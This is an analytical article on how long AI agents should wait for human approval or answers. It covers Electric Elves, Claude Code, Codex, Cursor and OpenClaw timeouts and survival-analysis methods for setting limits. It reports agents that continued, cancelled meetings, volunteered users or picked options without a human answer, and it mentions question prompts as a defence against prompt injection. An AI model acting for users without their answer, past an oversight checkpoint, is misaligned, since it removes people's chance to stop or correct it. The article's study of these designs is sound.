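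Timeouts can add to the strain by expiring together. In the earlier example, 30 weekend requests all time out at 11:00 on Monday. To answer them all, the engineer has only four minutes for each five-minute check, or 80% of the time she needs. The 60-second countdown was about as tight, since the puzzles took 76 seconds with AI advice and no timer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such overload can make reviews superficial long before any specific failure gets through, so a record with no failures doesn't show that the reviewers are coping.

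### The shortest useful timeout

An approver can't give a considered answer before she has noticed the request, read it and looked into it. A timeout should therefore be at least:

time to notice + time to read + time to investigate

In the phone study described earlier, people took a median of 6.6 minutes to view a chat notification on a weekday. Hossain's volunteers took 23 seconds to read and judge a request that showed the exact action. That may be enough time to judge a two-line command that only lists some files, in which case the minimum timeout would be about 7 minutes.

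But a short command may not show everything it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so the engineer has to open the script. If it is about as hard to check as one of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, she needs roughly another 10.8 minutes.

Suppose a 400-line change consists of ten functions, each as hard to check as one of those tasks. Reviewing it would take 108 minutes at the pace of the participants who fixed the defects, and 58 minutes at the pace of those who missed them. These estimates are rough because the participants' times also include working with the agent and repairing the code, and a reviewer who knows the program may be much faster.

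| Stage | Command that lists files | Command that runs a script | 400-line code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 6.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Read | 0.4 minutes | 0.4 minutes | Part of the review |
| Investigate | None | 10.8 minutes | 108 minutes |
| Minimum | About 7 minutes | About 18 minutes | About 115 minutes |

These are typical times, so many approvers would need longer. If the limit allows an hour for noticing the request, which covers most of the chat notifications in the phone study, the minimum rises to about 71 minutes for the script and nearly three hours for the code change. An approver already at her desk may notice the request within a minute, but she still needs the same amount of time to investigate.

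The five-minute defaults in some agent software are too short for all three requests. Timeouts between zero and the minimum are usually a poor choice, because the agent interrupts the engineer and waits, but gets either no answer or an unchecked one. If the minimum is longer than a hard deadline allows, the agent should ask a smaller question or use its fallback immediately. For example, the auditors' deadline leaves the agent only 70 minutes to wait, so it shouldn't ask for a 115-minute code review.

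### Countdowns, extensions and forgotten requests

The alien puzzles suggest that a visible countdown can hurry people even when running out of time has no consequences. Stating the expiry as a time of day, such as 18:00, is probably better because it lets the engineer plan without watching the seconds. With a two-hour timeout and a check that takes 11 minutes, she should feel little pressure unless she opens the request late, for example at 17:55, when only five minutes remain.

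The agent can avoid this by extending the timeout when she opens the request, up to any hard deadline. Eleven more minutes cost $22 at $2 a minute, so if an answer is worth $300, the extension is worthwhile when she is at least about 7% likely to finish in that time.

Extending the time automatically seems safer than waiting for the reviewer to ask, given how confident people were about defects they had missed. Keyboard activity is also a poor guide to whether the reviewer is still working. Dissanayake's participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. An agent that assumed a reviewer had left when she stopped typing could cut off the most careful reviewers.

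The main argument for a tight, visible deadline is that people postpone open-ended requests and then forget them. Barabási's to-do-list model makes this plausible, and a deadline might move a request up the list. The experiments above didn't test that effect, because their participants were already working on the task.

The experiments do give an idea of how large a countdown's benefit would have to be. If the agent proceeds when nobody answers, the share of bad actions stopped is the share of requests answered times the share of bad ones that the approver rejects. Suppose engineers answer 85% of requests without a countdown and resist bad advice as often as the puzzle solvers did, 59% of the time without a countdown and 41% with one. They would then stop 50% of bad actions without a countdown and at most 41% with one, even if they answered every request.

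If the engineers have to give their own view before seeing the agent's, the puzzle results are 64% and 56%, and the countdown would have to raise the share of requests answered from 85% to over 97%. A reminder could reduce forgetting without rushing the check. If it raised the share answered from 85% to 90% without changing the engineers' judgement, they would stop 53% of bad actions instead of 50%.

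## Deployed agents that stopped waiting

Unlike participants in those experiments, who could see the clock, users of several real agents learned about a time limit only when the agent stopped waiting for them. One case, from 2000, involves Electric Elves, the office agents behind the stopping rule. The others involve coding agents and personal assistants from 2026.

### Electric Elves

Each member of the University of Southern California research group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings and volunteer its user to give a talk. It contacted users through a window on their computer or through a handheld device.

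Scerri and colleagues designed the first version of Friday to learn from its user. At each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it could decide such cases alone in future. When the rules it learned required asking the user, it waited indefinitely. Coworkers waited in meeting rooms for word about an absent user while that user's agent was still waiting for a reply.

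A five-minute limit helped at first, but once the agents ran around the clock, the researchers saw four dramatic failures. Two involved the limit: one agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user hadn't replied in five minutes, and another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. In the other two, one agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, and one postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. These two failures came from badly learned rules, so a longer timeout probably wouldn't have prevented them.

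A five-minute limit was reasonable for only one of the ways the agents asked. The table gives the paper's average reply times. The last column assumes a constant response rate, as Scerri and colleagues did in their calculations.

| Request | Average reply time | Answered within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Window on the user's computer | 5 minutes | 63% |
| Message to a handheld device | 1 hour | 8% |
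| Whether to give a talk | 2 days | 0.2% |

Real reply rates usually fall over time, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Even so, an agent that gave its user five minutes to decide about a talk was effectively deciding alone. Scerri and colleagues calculate that a five-minute limit works well when the agent's decisions are about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's are worth ten times as much.

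The replacement used the equations described earlier to weigh the harm from a mistake against the harm from delay, given the user's location and the type of meeting. It could also postpone the meeting, for example by 15 minutes, to gain time. The program applied a larger penalty to each further postponement and ruled out a fourth, which prevented another series of 50 postponements.

Users could overrule the program in particular situations. Some stopped it from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some made it ask whenever they were likely to answer, such as when they were in their office at the time of a meeting.

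Scerri and colleagues scored several plans in six situations and compared them with what the deployed agents did. Waiting indefinitely had a negative score in all six.

| Meeting and user's location | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide | Deployed agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 41.9 | 42.05 | Postpone twice, ask, postpone, decide |
| Small, away from the department | 31.4 | 28.0 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
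| Small, at the meeting place | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, decide |
| Large, in the office | 30.74 | 30.65 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | 7.7 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, at the meeting place | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, decide |

These scores give little reason to postpone. Adding a postponement after asking gained 0.15 points in one situation and lost up to 6.9 in the others. The deployed agents postponed anyway, mostly before asking, because they tracked their users' movements and could learn more by waiting. The calculation assumed that users stayed where they were, so it left out the benefit of learning more. It also assumed that the agent took over at the best possible moment, so none of the scores apply to the fixed five-minute limit that had failed.

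In the trial, ten people used the new version heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without help. None of the four failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were typically things like asking a few minutes too early.

But the users were the research group, including the paper's authors, and nobody kept using the old version for comparison. The researchers had replaced the learned rules along with the timeout, so the trial can't separate the two effects. They acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether the agents' decisions were the best possible. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case the agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

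One part of the system, choosing a speaker for the research meeting, needed only a simpler method. The agent collected offers and gave the team leader time to decide before it chose someone itself. The harm from delay and the pattern of offers hardly changed from one meeting to the next, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the planning program with three lines of code. On the logs of three past selections, the old and new versions stopped waiting within a few hours of each other, in a process that could last several days. A simple rule can therefore work well if the requests are similar enough.

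### Questions and permission requests

The 2026 disputes are mostly about clarifying questions, in which the agent asks what the user wants, such as which database to use for a new project. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes these from permission requests, in which the agent asks whether it may do something, such as delete files. Both pause the agent until the developer's application returns a response.

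Permission requests and questions both count as approval requests here, since each asks a person to decide something. An agent can treat an unanswered permission request as a refusal, but if nobody says which database to use, it has to pick one, work on something else or stop. A product may therefore block every unapproved command and still let its agent answer its own questions.

A question about preferences can also be a request for approval. If an agent asks "Should I keep the old customer table or replace it?", answering "replace" may permit it to delete the old table. If the agent already has permission to change the database, this question may be the user's only chance to prevent the deletion.

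### Claude Code's 60 seconds

Claude Code asks clarifying questions in a dialog with several options. According to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (away from keyboard), Anthropic released version 2.1.198 on 1 July 2026 with a timer that made the agent continue after 60 seconds without a response. Anthropic hadn't documented the change. Users in a GitHub thread, which collected 384 thumbs-ups and 143 comments, shared a hidden setting that turned off the timer.

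The article's title is misleading because the timer applied to questions, not permission prompts. Anthropic confirms this in its release note, saying that the question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users can opt in to an idle timeout.

That release was version 2.1.200. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) described the new setting on 5 July, so the reversal took at most four days. Users can choose 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or "never", which is the default. When the time runs out, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected in the dialog.

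The setting works only in a user's personal settings file, which makes some sense because people reply at such different speeds. But a shared project file can't turn the timer off for everyone, so one developer could choose 60 seconds on a project where the rest of the team wants the agent to wait.

*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Code three times picked an option and started work while the writer was still choosing. The post is dated 9 July, after the reversal, so the writer had probably not updated yet.

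Sixty seconds is short even for someone at the keyboard, so it isn't surprising that some users were still thinking when the minute ended. If people took as long to answer questions as the developers in Zhu and colleagues' data took to send their next message, a one-minute timer would run out before about 61% of answers arrived, a five-minute timer before 37% and a ten-minute timer before 24%. These shares are probably too high, since many of the gaps between messages weren't waits for an answer.

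Thariq, the Claude Code developer who made the change, explained on the discussion site Hacker News that people began giving the agent longer jobs as models improved, and many told him that its questions were unexpectedly blocking them. He said feedback inside Anthropic was good. He apologised for the rollout and wrote that the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the release notes.

He also wrote that he hadn't intended the question tool as a "safety gate", but that some users had come to rely on it as one. One commenter had built points into a workflow where a person had to answer before the agent could continue. Another saw the questions as a last defence against prompt injection, which is hidden instructions in text the agent reads. A third had looked away to check product documentation for an answer, and the agent had moved on by the time they looked back.

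### Codex lets the model set a limit

In OpenAI's Codex, the model can set a time limit on a question it asks the user. It asks by calling a tool during a task, according to Rao's *Feat*, the code change that added the tool. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation describes the tool as experimental and says it shows the user one to three short questions.

The limit comes from an optional field called `autoResolutionMs`, as Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, explains, citing OpenAI's documentation. If the model fills in the field, the program displaying the question may resolve it after that many milliseconds. The guide addresses users who saw Codex answer its own questions after 60 seconds. (Mercer is a pen name for a team at Aident, which sells software for connecting agents to other services.)

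So the model sets the timeout length, enforcement depends on the program displaying the question, and the user has no simple switch. Mercer reports that a request for one was still open in OpenAI's issue tracker on 31 July 2026. A commenter replying to Thariq said OpenAI had refused, but an open request doesn't establish that. The commenter also said some users had added the option to their own copies of the open-source code.

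Mercer suggests instructing Codex to leave the field out, but notes that some users who did this still saw the timer. A more reliable fix is a small script that deletes the field from each question before the user sees it. To test this, Mercer suggests asking for a harmless choice, waiting at least 75 seconds and checking that Codex hasn't picked anything.

A model that sets its own time limit often can't detect whether the user has left or is reading the code, which matters more than the difficulty of the question. Letting the model set the limit still has some merit, since it could choose one based on the question and allow ten minutes for a hard one.

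### Cursor's false skips

Complaints about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, began before the Claude Code change. In April 2026, a user left a question open overnight, and after about 44 seconds the agent received a message that the user had skipped it. DevinBaillie (2026), in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, then ran eight tests without submitting an answer. All eight ended in the same false message, after delays ranging from 18 minutes to 3 hours 17 minutes. Delays for the same kind of question differed by a factor of up to 7.6.

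In one case, the message reached the agent while the user was typing an answer. The dialog stayed on the screen, so the user could finish typing and press "Continue" without knowing the answer would have no effect.

Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and traced it to dropped connections. When a connection closed after sitting idle, the editor resolved the open question with an empty result, which it then translated into "skipped by the user". The length of the wait therefore depended on network equipment and software unrelated to the approver, and nobody had chosen it.

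Cursor also seems to have had a deliberate timeout. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user complained that the agent asked up to ten questions at once and moved on before the user could research the answers. A staff member replied that users couldn't adjust the timeout and defended the default as best for most people, but acknowledged that the model couldn't tell a timeout from a deliberate skip.

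A user who presses "Skip" has seen the question and left the choice to the agent, but a timeout doesn't show that anyone saw it. Treating a timeout as a skip would also distort a company's records of response times. The 44-second false skip would count as a quick response, when it was a censored wait, meaning the user had not responded within 44 seconds.

In June, staff responded to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* by saying that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user who reported the problem tested this by leaving a question alone, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without submitting it. The question timed out each time, though typing seemed to delay the timeout.

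Staff later told DevinBaillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting, even if the connection drops. They had decided against a separate timeout message because a skip should now happen only when the user asks for one.

In August, a user of version 3.15 made the opposite complaint in *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, reporting that the agent appeared to freeze during long jobs. According to the reply, the agent had paused for an answer, and the user could answer or skip to resume.

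### OpenClaw's two limits

OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through Slack, Telegram and other chat apps, has separate time limits for questions and permissions. Its question tool is meant for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user", according to OpenClaw's *Ask user*. The default limit is 15 minutes, and the agent can set anything from 30 seconds to an hour. If time runs out, the tool returns "no_answer", and OpenClaw continues using its best judgement.

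Unlike Cursor's false skip, that result shows the model that nobody answered. But the fallback fits poorly with the tool's purpose, because 15 minutes without an answer doesn't make the agent any better at making a decision that belongs to the user.

For permission requests, by contrast, OpenClaw reports a denial to the agent if nobody decides before the timeout. A separate setting determines what happens if OpenClaw needs approval but can't ask for it. The example in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* also sets this to "deny".

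When Codex runs inside OpenClaw and hands a call to OpenClaw, a person has ten minutes to approve it, according to OpenClaw's *Codex timeouts and turn settlement*. The surrounding call has a limit of 15.5 minutes, which leaves 5.5 minutes to prepare and carry out the change. The model can't change this limit, and an approval has no effect after the run that requested it closes.

OpenClaw therefore allows less time for these approvals than for ordinary questions. This is reasonable because the agent goes ahead without the user only when a question times out.

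| Product and request | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.198, questions | 60 seconds | The agent continues |
| Claude Code 2.1.200, questions | None by default; 60 seconds, 5 or 10 minutes optional | The agent takes the selected option, if the user turned the timer on |
| Codex, questions | Set by the model; 60 seconds in users' reports | The program may choose an answer |
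| Cursor before 3.10, questions | From 44 seconds to over 3 hours | The agent receives a false "skipped" message |
| Cursor from 3.10, questions | None | The agent keeps waiting |
| OpenClaw, questions | 15 minutes by default | The agent uses its own judgement |
| OpenClaw, approval of calls from Codex | 10 minutes | The call doesn't go ahead |

### Should an agent continue without an answer?

The case for letting agents continue without an answer is that people lose a lot of time when one stops early in a long job. Even the blogger whose criticism of Claude Code started the Hacker News discussion had sometimes left an agent to do hours of work and returned to find that it had stopped near the start to ask a question. A commenter argued that current models choose well enough for users to correct them afterwards, which makes it easier to run many agents at once.

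Supporters also dispute that questions protect users, because an agent about to do something harmful may not ask first. They say users should restrict what the agent can reach instead. This is partly right, since a sandbox can keep the agent away from the production database, but it won't stop the agent from spending the night building the wrong feature.

Opponents reply that silence carries no information about what the user wants. The user may be asleep, reading the code, or still typing an answer that rejects both options. Wrong guesses use up tokens and leave work to undo, and some can't be undone. One commenter worried about edits to files that had no saved version. Another had once rebuilt a deleted project from the agent's conversation history, but that method wouldn't reverse changes to a remote server.

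Much of the disagreement comes down to whether the user is there. Suppose a developer leaves a job running overnight, and having it finished by morning is worth $200. The agent's preferred option is right 80% of the time, and a wrong choice wastes the night and costs another $50 to undo. Continuing is worth:

0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $50 = $150

Waiting until morning gains nothing, so the agent should continue, and if it knows the developer has gone to bed, it needn't wait 60 seconds first. Now suppose the developer is at the desk and needs three minutes to think, and each minute of delay costs $1. Waiting costs $3 but avoids a 20% chance of having to undo $50 of work, an expected saving of $10, so the 60-second timer is too short in this case.

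Whether an agent should continue without an answer also depends on the cost of a wrong guess. In the overnight example, continuing stops being worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $800 to fix. Replacing a customer table that has no backup could easily cost more than that, whereas choosing the wrong chart colour never would. One commenter pointed out that the same tool handles authorisation, missing information and preferences, and argued that these shouldn't share a timeout.

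Several people on both sides came close to this position. Some wanted a timer that users could turn on for a single session, with a permanent block on anything irreversible. Mercer suggests letting an unattended agent take the narrowest option for read-only research, but making it wait before writing data, sending messages, or buying or deleting anything. Another user told the agent they were going to make dinner and would be away for two hours, and found this usually worked.

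An agent that doesn't treat silence as an answer can leave the disputed part undone and carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. This is compatible with Joshi's rule that software should never answer for the user. The rule stops all work only when the whole job depends on the missing answer, and in that case the best time to ask is before the user leaves.

### What complaints can't show

The complaints show that these timers fired while people were present, and Cursor's staff confirmed that its false skips came from a bug. The complaints can't show how often either happened. The number of affected users isn't public, so the 384 thumbs-ups could represent about 4% of them if there were 10,000, or 0.04% if there were a million. Users had little reason to join the thread if the timer let their agent finish overnight, and no reason to if they never noticed the agent's choice.

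The threads also don't show how often the agent chose wrongly, because users are more likely to remember an unwanted choice than one they would have made themselves. Users mainly describe losing answers they had typed, wasting tokens and having the agent work in the wrong direction. They warn about deleted files and broken databases only as things that could happen.

DevinBaillie's tests avoid some of these problems because the user planned them and reported all eight results, but they come from one person's computer, running one version of Cursor over about 15 hours. The tests show that the delay varied greatly, but a user on another network might never have seen a false skip.

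The Electric Elves record has a similar gap. Scerri and colleagues describe two failures that involved the five-minute limit but don't report how many times it expired. Two bad decisions in 20 expirations would be a serious problem, but two in 2,000 might be acceptable to avoid leaving people waiting in meeting rooms.

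## Setting a timeout from one's own records

A company can avoid the gap in the Electric Elves record by logging every request, including the ones nobody answered. After a few months, it can base its timeouts on how its own approvers behave.

### What to record

| For each request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| When the agent sent it and when it arrived | Separates slow delivery from slow people |
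| When the approver first saw it | Separates unseen requests from slow decisions |
| When and how the wait ended: approved, edited, rejected, withdrawn, passed on or timed out | Shows which waits ended without an answer |
| Channel, such as email or a pop-up | People answer some channels much faster |
| Approver's local time | Nights and weekends need separate treatment |
| Type of request | Stakes and checking times differ |
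| Any answer that came after the timeout | Shows what a longer wait would have gained |

A company could classify its requests using the list in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, which sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. Sending a payment, for example, is harder to undo than drafting an email, which is fully reversible. The log should also include the timeout in effect and the version of the approval page, since a redesign can make older response times useless.

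### Why averaging the answers misleads

Suppose an agent with a 60-minute timeout has sent ten requests. Six got answers after 2, 4, 5, 9, 15 and 30 minutes. The agent withdrew one after 20 minutes because it had found the answer itself, and three were still unanswered at 60 minutes.

The six answers took a median of 7 minutes and a mean of about 11. Both figures are too low because they leave out the four requests that had waited at least 20 minutes without an answer. It took 15 minutes for half of the ten requests to be answered.

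*A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (2019) also rejects averaging when estimating how fast software projects reply to problems reported on GitHub, because some reports never get a reply. A few very late answers also inflate the mean, as they do with email. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found that accepted answers on a support forum for Galaxy, a system for running scientific analyses, took a median of 1.13 days but a mean of 65.

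### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The standard correction comes from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a study ends and others drop out of contact. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, estimate the share of cases that last beyond any given time without assuming a particular curve. For approval requests, the method has three steps:

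1. List the times at which answers arrived, in order.
2. At each time, count the requests still open just before it, and work out what share of them stayed open.
3. Multiply these shares together.

In symbols, if *n*ᵢ requests are open just before time *t*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ of them get an answer then, the share still unanswered after time *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = the product of (*n*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ over all answer times up to *t*

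| Minutes | Open just before | What happened | Share that stayed open | Estimated share unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | One answer | 9/10 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | One answer | 8/9 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | One answer | 7/8 | 70% |
| 9 | 7 | One answer | 6/7 | 60% |
| 15 | 6 | One answer | 5/6 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | One withdrawn | No change | 50% |
| 30 | 4 | One answer | 3/4 | 37.5% |
| 60 | 3 | Three timed out | No change | 37.5% |

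The corrected median is 15 minutes, about twice the median for answered requests alone, and 37.5% of requests remain unanswered at 60 minutes. The withdrawn request counts as open for its first 20 minutes and then leaves the calculation. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, each case contributes information for as long as it is known to have had no event. The unanswered share would be 33% if the withdrawn request were dropped entirely and 40% if it were treated as unanswered.

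The method can also combine records from periods with different timeouts. Kaplan and Meier give the example of 100 items tested for two years and 1,000 tested for only one. In total, 280 of the 1,100 items (25.5%) survived the first year. Half of the 30 survivors that stayed on test also survived the second, so the estimated two-year survival rate is 25.5% × 50%, or 12.7%. Leaving out the 250 survivors not observed in their second year would give 15 survivors out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". A company would make the same mistake if it lengthened its timeout and then excluded from its estimate the requests that had timed out under the old one.

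Ten requests are too few for a reliable estimate. By Kaplan and Meier's formula, the 37.5% estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 69%. With 1,000 requests in the same pattern, the range would shrink to about three points either side of the estimate.

In the Galaxy project, proposals from members reached a decision faster than those from outsiders, so separate curves for different groups can be worthwhile. But the records should not be split too finely, because Kaplan and Meier warn that averaging many estimates from very small samples tends to give a biased result. A company with eight records per approver should pool them into one curve rather than average the approvers' separate curves.

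### Withdrawn requests and the last observed minute

The estimate assumes that a withdrawn request would have been as likely to get a later answer as the others still open at that moment. Kaplan and Meier say this kind of assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". In the model by Wang and colleagues, agents withdraw the questions they answer themselves. These may well be the easy ones, which a person would also have answered quickly. If so, the estimate overstates how long people take to answer.

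If one request in ten is withdrawn, the share still unanswered after an hour would have been 30% if the person would have answered the withdrawn request by then, and 40% if not. When many requests are withdrawn, this range becomes too wide to be useful. The recorded times can't show whether withdrawals are independent of response times, because Kaplan and Meier show that a model with independent withdrawals can always reproduce them. Plotting a separate curve for each type of request helps if withdrawn and open requests of the same type are reasonably alike.

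Timeouts can break the assumption too. For example, urgent requests might time out after ten minutes and others after an hour. If people also answer urgent requests faster, the pooled curve's data after ten minutes come only from the slower group.

These ten requests can't be used to estimate anything past 60 minutes, so the share still unanswered after two hours could be anything from zero to 37.5%. For the same reason, a company that starts with a five-minute timeout can collect thousands of records without learning whether ten minutes would have been better. It is better to start with a long limit, such as the ski-rental one, and shorten it later.

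Recording late answers extends the curve without making the agent wait. Suppose reviewers click "approve" on two of the three timed-out requests, one at 75 minutes and the other at 180. The agent should ignore both clicks, but they can be logged as answers at those times. The estimated share of requests still unanswered then falls to 25% after 75 minutes and 12.5% after 180.

The number of late answers probably understates how many more requests would be answered with a longer timeout, since few people bother to decide on a request marked "expired". Kaplan and Meier suggest following up a random sample of the cases a study has lost track of. A company can do something similar by leaving a few randomly chosen low-risk requests open for a day.

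### A percentile or a balance of costs

A common way to set a timeout is to make it long enough for a chosen percentage of replies to arrive. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes how Amazon's engineers do this when one program calls another. They choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the limit at the time within which 99.9% of calls finish. If almost all calls take about the same time, they add padding so that a slight slowdown doesn't cause many timeouts.

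When people answer the requests, "long enough for 95% of answers" could mean 95% of the answers that arrive or answers to 95% of all requests. Six of the ten requests were answered, all within 30 minutes, but the other four were still unanswered after the full hour, so even an hour wasn't long enough for 95% of requests. A worse problem is that the percentile depends only on how fast people reply, so it gives the same timeout for trivial and dangerous requests.

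If the reply rate falls as 1/(*t* + 10) per minute, as earlier, 95% of answers arrive within 190 minutes. The table compares a 190-minute timeout with the stopping rule, which balances the value of an answer against the loss from delay. Gains are averages per request, relative to using the fallback immediately.

| Request | Answer value | Delay cost | Gain with the 95% limit | Gain with the stopping rule |
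|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying extra for a courier | $12 | $1 a minute | −$18.56 | $0.18 (2 minutes) |
| Ordinary request | $300 | $2 a minute | $225 | $226 (140 minutes) |
| Deletion that goes ahead without an answer | $2,000 | $2 a minute | $1,840 | $1,888 (16.5 hours) |

The percentile works well for the ordinary request by luck. At 190 minutes the response rate is 1 in 200 per minute, so that timeout is exactly right only when an answer is worth 200 minutes of delay. Every percentile implies some number of minutes that an answer is worth, but a company that picks 95% because it seems thorough won't know that number. If all its requests have similar stakes, the company can calculate the best timeout once and use the matching percentile from then on.

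A company can also apply the cost rule directly to its Kaplan–Meier estimate, without fitting a curve. If delay costs a steady amount per minute, the average gain from a timeout of *T* is:

answer value × share answered by *T* − delay cost × average wait

The average wait, including requests that time out, equals the area under the curve of unanswered requests from zero to *T*. Medical statisticians call this the restricted mean, and *Restricted mean survival time* uses it to compare treatments. The next table applies the formula to the ten requests, with each minute of delay costing $2.

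| Timeout | Share answered | Average wait | Gain if an answer is worth $300 | Gain if it is worth $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 40% | 7.4 minutes | $105 | $9 |
| 15 minutes | 50% | 11 minutes | $128 | $8 |
| 30 minutes | 62.5% | 18.5 minutes | $151 | $1 |
| 60 minutes | 62.5% | 29.8 minutes | $128 | −$22 |

The best timeout is 30 minutes for the $300 answer and 9 minutes for the $60 one, though the approvers are equally fast in both cases. With so few records, the best timeout always exactly matches one of the recorded response times, so the timeout used in practice should be a few minutes longer.

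### Three timeouts from start to finish

The following examples use a smooth curve that combines the falling reply rate with some requests that never get an answer. If *u* is the share never answered and *m* is the median response time of the rest, the share still unanswered after *t* minutes is:

*S*(*t*) = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*/(*t* + *m*)

For an answer value *V* and a steady delay cost *c* per minute, the stopping rule then gives:

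*T* = [√(*a*² + 4*uaV*/*c*) − *a*]/(2*u*) − *m*, where *a* = (1 − *u*) × *m*

All the inputs are assumptions.

| Assumed input | Code question | Payment | Database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of request | 11:00 | 13:30 | 22:00 |
| Fallback | The agent chooses | No payment today | The change waits for next month's release |
| Answer value | $9 | $270 | $180 |
| Delay cost | $15 an hour | $1 an hour | $8 an hour |
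| Median response time, if answered | 3 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes, from 09:00 |
| Never answered | 10% | 10% | 15% |

#### A routine code question

A coding agent asks a developer which of two date libraries to use. If the agent chooses by itself, it is wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong choice costs $50 to undo, so the developer's answer saves $10 on average. Answering takes a minute of her time, worth $1, so the net saving is $9. The wait holds up about a quarter of her work, which costs $15 an hour.

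The formula gives a timeout of 17 minutes, by which time 77% of such questions have an answer. The average gain is $5.18. Interrupting the developer also has a cost, but it doesn't depend on how long the agent waits, so it affects only whether to ask. Asking is still worthwhile if this cost is $2.

#### A payment with a same-day deadline

An agent asks a finance manager to approve a $40,000 payment to a supplier. The bank stops taking same-day payments at 16:00, and paying tomorrow means a $600 late fee. Suppose 5% of the agent's payments would go to a wrong account and be lost, and the manager fails to notice 15% of those. Since the fallback is not to pay, her answer is worth:

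0.95 × $600 − 0.05 × 0.15 × $40,000 = $570 − $300 = $270

Waiting loses almost nothing here, so the formula gives a timeout of nearly 27 hours, and the deadline sets the timeout instead. Sending the payment takes 10 minutes and the company wants a 10-minute margin, so the timer should fire at 15:40, 130 minutes after the request. The manager answers within that time in 78% of cases. If the agent had asked 130 minutes earlier, at 11:20, the chance of an answer by 15:40 would have been 84%.

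#### An overnight database change

At 22:00 an agent asks to reorganise a slow database table. The engineer who reviews such requests works from 09:00 to 17:00, and nobody is on call for them. She approves 90% of them, and a good change saves $200 if it is made this month, so her answer is worth $180 on average. A bad change is easy to undo, so her mistakes cost little. While the request is open, the agent keeps a test copy of the database running at $8 an hour.

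The agent must first decide whether to hold the request overnight. Holding it for those eleven hours costs $88. From 09:00, the formula gives a wait of 6 hours and 11 minutes, with an average gain of $125. Holding the request therefore gains an average of $37 after the overnight cost, so the timer should fire at 15:11 the next day.

The 95% rule would give very different limits. For the code question it gives 57 minutes, which reduces the average gain from $5.18 to $4.25. For the payment it gives 380 minutes, so the timer would fire at 19:50, almost four hours after the bank's cut-off. For the database change it gives nine and a half hours, which on a wall clock would end at 07:30, before the engineer starts work.

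### Which inputs matter most

The next table halves and doubles each input in turn, leaving the others alone.

| Change | Code question | Payment | Database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 minutes | 15:40 | 15:11 next day |
| Answer value halved | 9 minutes | 15:40 | Don't wait |
| Answer value doubled | 30 minutes | 15:40 | 17:00 next day |
| Delay cost halved | 30 minutes | 15:40 | 17:00 next day |
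| Delay cost doubled | 9 minutes | 15:40 | Don't wait |
| Median response time halved | 15 minutes | 15:40 | 13:44 next day |
| Median response time doubled | 19 minutes | 15:40 | 16:48 next day |
| Share never answered halved | 22 minutes | 15:40 | 17:00 next day |
| Share never answered doubled | 13 minutes | 15:40 | 13:04 next day |

For the code question, the answer value and the delay cost matter most, and the median response time, which is the easiest input to measure, matters least. Still, if the company keeps the 17-minute timeout when one of the inputs is really half or twice what it assumed, it loses at most about 31 cents per question.

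For the database change, the same errors can reverse the decision to hold overnight. If the test copy actually costs $16 an hour, holding overnight costs $176, which is more than the whole wait could gain. Even when an input makes a longer wait worthwhile, the agent stops at 17:00 because a second night would cost more than the remaining chance of an answer is worth.

None of these changes affects the payment's timeout, but its answer value depends on several other guesses. If the manager misses 30% of wrong payments instead of 15%, her answer is worth −$30, and the agent should refuse without asking. Doubling the share of wrong payments or halving the late fee also makes the value negative. In Yan's experiment, the volunteers who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. If the manager missed wrong payments at that rate, each answer from her would cost the company $230.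 The company should therefore test how many wrong payments she catches before it measures how fast she replies.

### What to monitor

Timeouts need revising because approvers' response times change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents over about seven months. The median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Under the falling pattern, in which an answer becomes less likely the longer a request waits, 75% of answers would arrive within a 12-hour timeout at the earlier median, but only 47% at the later one.

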